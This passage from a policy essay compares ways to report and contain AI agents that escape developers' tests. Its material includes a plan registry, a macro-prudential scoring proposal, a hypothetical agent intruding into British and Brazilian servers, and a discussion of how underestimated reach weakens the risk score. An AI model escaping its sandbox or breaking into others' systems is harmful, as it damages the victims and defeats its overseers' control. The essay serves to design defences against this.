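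Many people could read the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans, because an attacker could learn from a plan how to delay a response or set off a false shutdown.

Organisations with good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger in their plan occurred. The bond would have to be large. If pausing a training run cost $20 million and the authority had only a 50% chance of proving that the trigger had occurred, a self-interested company would keep its promise only if the bond exceeded $40 million.

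The minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, somebody to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary crisis. It could start without a new law and would help find contradictions and missing contacts. But without bonds or other penalties, it would not make a company keep an expensive promise, just as pledges did not bind the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

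Mengesha concedes that the registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios might be too narrow to include the next crisis or too broad to help anyone prepare. Filed plans could create false confidence, and some organisations might file them for show. Companies could try to narrow the list of threats, while officials could try to widen it to gain power. Exercises would help with the problems with scenarios and plans by revealing missing scenarios and plans that staff cannot carry out, but they would do little about the struggle over who writes the list.

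### The macro-prudential proposal

Bank regulators use "macro-prudential" for rules that protect the whole financial system rather than a single bank. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that developers use internally. Those systems are a good place to start, since most of the year's known escapes began in internal tests. The paper proposes one layer for handling warnings and another for deciding how strict a developer's safeguards should be.

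The first layer adapts an earlier design with three roles:

- Finders discover a problem. They include developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators.
- A coordinator receives their reports, judges how urgent they are and looks for links between them.
- Defenders act on the reports. Separate groups handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models.

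Defenders would have instructions ready for steps such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. Technical staff from developers could join the groups but would have to step aside when their own company's report came up.

The coordinator's main advantage is that it can see several companies at once. Mehta wants it to track what they share, including cloud providers, testing tools and outside suppliers. A coordinator that had received reports of two escapes from tests supported by Irregular, a contractor, could have warned Irregular's other clients.

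The second layer uses three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying the computing power used to train it (*C*) by its autonomy (*A*) and its reach (*R*), both ranging from 0 to 1. The second counts the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, with less weight given to hours from testers with limited access. For example, a thousand hours by fully independent testers who could use only the public interface would count as 200. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model that scores badly would need tighter network isolation, more audits or a slower release.

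The July attack shows that the damage formula gives too low a score when a developer underestimates its model's reach, *R*. A model with *C* set at 100 and *A* at 1 scores only 1 if its developer believes it is sealed in a sandbox and sets *R* at 0.01. If the model can in fact reach half the systems that the most widely deployed model can, it should score 50. Mehta sets a minimum for *R* and would recalculate the score when a model's reach changes, but OpenAI took days to realise that its agents' reach had changed. The reporting layer is therefore more convincing than the formula.

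Mehta would have the US Commerce Department's export control bureau receive reports and the government's AI testing centre assess them, but acknowledges that neither has the power to require reports. Mehta would therefore begin with a voluntary pilot that Congress could later turn into law. Because a hostile government might then inherit the system and use it to spy on or coerce companies, Mehta would limit what officials may collect, punish misuse and make the law expire unless legislators renew it. Nobody has yet tested the design, but Mehta proposes exercises to measure how quickly a report reaches the right people.

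The registry and the reporting layer would work well together. The defenders need instructions, and the registry would show whether developers and cloud providers were ready to carry them out.

### One incident in three regimes

An AI agent that a Californian developer is testing gets into the servers of a shipping company in Britain and then those of a port operator in Brazil. The developer rents its machines from a large cloud provider. The British company notices the intruder and records its network address, but does not know who owns the address. The port operator does not notice the intrusion.

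The times below are invented. They are counted from when the British company asks for help, and they assume that each regime works as its founders hope.

- Developers: the consortium forwards the request to its members within an hour. The developer takes 24 hours to find the agent in its logs, tells the British company, and stops the agent an hour later.
- Cloud providers: the provider traces the address and warns the developer within an hour. If the agent is still active 30 minutes later, the provider cuts the connection.
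- Two governments: a British agency takes four hours to check the request and send it to Washington, where officials take another four to approve it and contact developers. The developer again takes 24 hours to find the agent and one more to stop it. The answer reaches the British company two hours after the developer finds the agent.

The table combines these results with the five tests.

| | Developers | Cloud providers | Two governments |
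|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the British company has an answer | 25 hours | One hour, without the developer's name | 34 hours, and probably longer between rivals |
| Time until the agent stops | 26 hours | 1.5 hours | 33 hours |
| Power to contain it | The developer can stop every copy it runs | The provider can disconnect its own machines only | Each can give orders at home if its law allows |
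| Who may remain uninformed | Both governments and non-member developers | The Brazilian company, other developers and all governments | Brazil's government and other developers |
| If no victim notices | A member can warn others once it finds the agent | Probably no warning | A warning only if the developer reports |
| Early knowledge | Mixed: members hold the logs but often misread them | Weak until a victim complains | Weak unless victims can report |
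| Coverage | Most leading American developers | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic | Good if one government is American; best for the United States and China |
| Power to act | Strong over a member's own models, weak over other members | Strong | Strong at home |
| Reason to act when it is costly | Weak | Weak | Strong after visible harm, weak for hidden near misses |
| Openness to later members | Fair | Fairly good | Good for friendly governments, poor for the United States and China |

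The cloud providers' lead depends on the British company having the right address and on the developer using rented machines. The governments' result depends mostly on whom US officials ask. If they had sent the address to the cloud provider rather than asking developers to search their logs, they could have found the developer after about nine hours instead of 32.

Connecting the regimes would improve on all three results. The provider would find the developer after one hour, and the agent would stop by 1.5 hours. If the developer filed the common record with its consortium and its government by the fourth hour, other developers could have it by the fifth, and Washington could warn Britain and Brazil by the eighth. As soon as the developer found the second intrusion in its logs, it could also warn the Brazilian company directly.

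### Which step should come first

Starting with developers relies on them to notice incidents and report them when silence would be easier. The advantage is that the people writing the first definitions would have real cases to work from. Gomez and colleagues argue that a reporting system needs usable data before it can have good definitions, and good definitions before it can set sensible triggers. Developers hold most of the data, but Gomez and colleagues also find that they have the least incentive to report, and treat this as an argument for making reports compulsory. A regime that starts with developers would therefore probably produce a good reporting form but too few reports, until a law or outside evaluators made up the shortfall.

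Cloud providers could start with much less in place, as long as they only trace attacks. They already keep the necessary records, and victims have strong reasons to complain. Tracing could begin before anyone agreed on a severity scale. However, other companies would learn little from it about why agents escape, and providers would need legal protection and independent review before they could carry out emergency shutdowns.

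Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a governments-first order. Countries would pass their own rules, connect them through the network of AI safety institutes, and eventually create an international agency to check compliance. Only countries with approved rules could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, which the other two orders lack. The plan assumes that large training runs remain the main source of danger and that the United States keeps its domestic rules in place. The federal reporting requirement that Belfield hoped to build on disappeared within months. He expected the full set of institutions to take years or decades.

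Tracing by cloud providers and reporting among developers can start at the same time, because neither depends on the other or on a new law. If both use the same record from the first day, legislators can later make that record compulsory instead of inventing another. Governments should name contacts and protect early reports without waiting for either to mature. Compulsory near-miss reports and emergency shutdowns would follow, once exercises and real cases had shown which triggers work.
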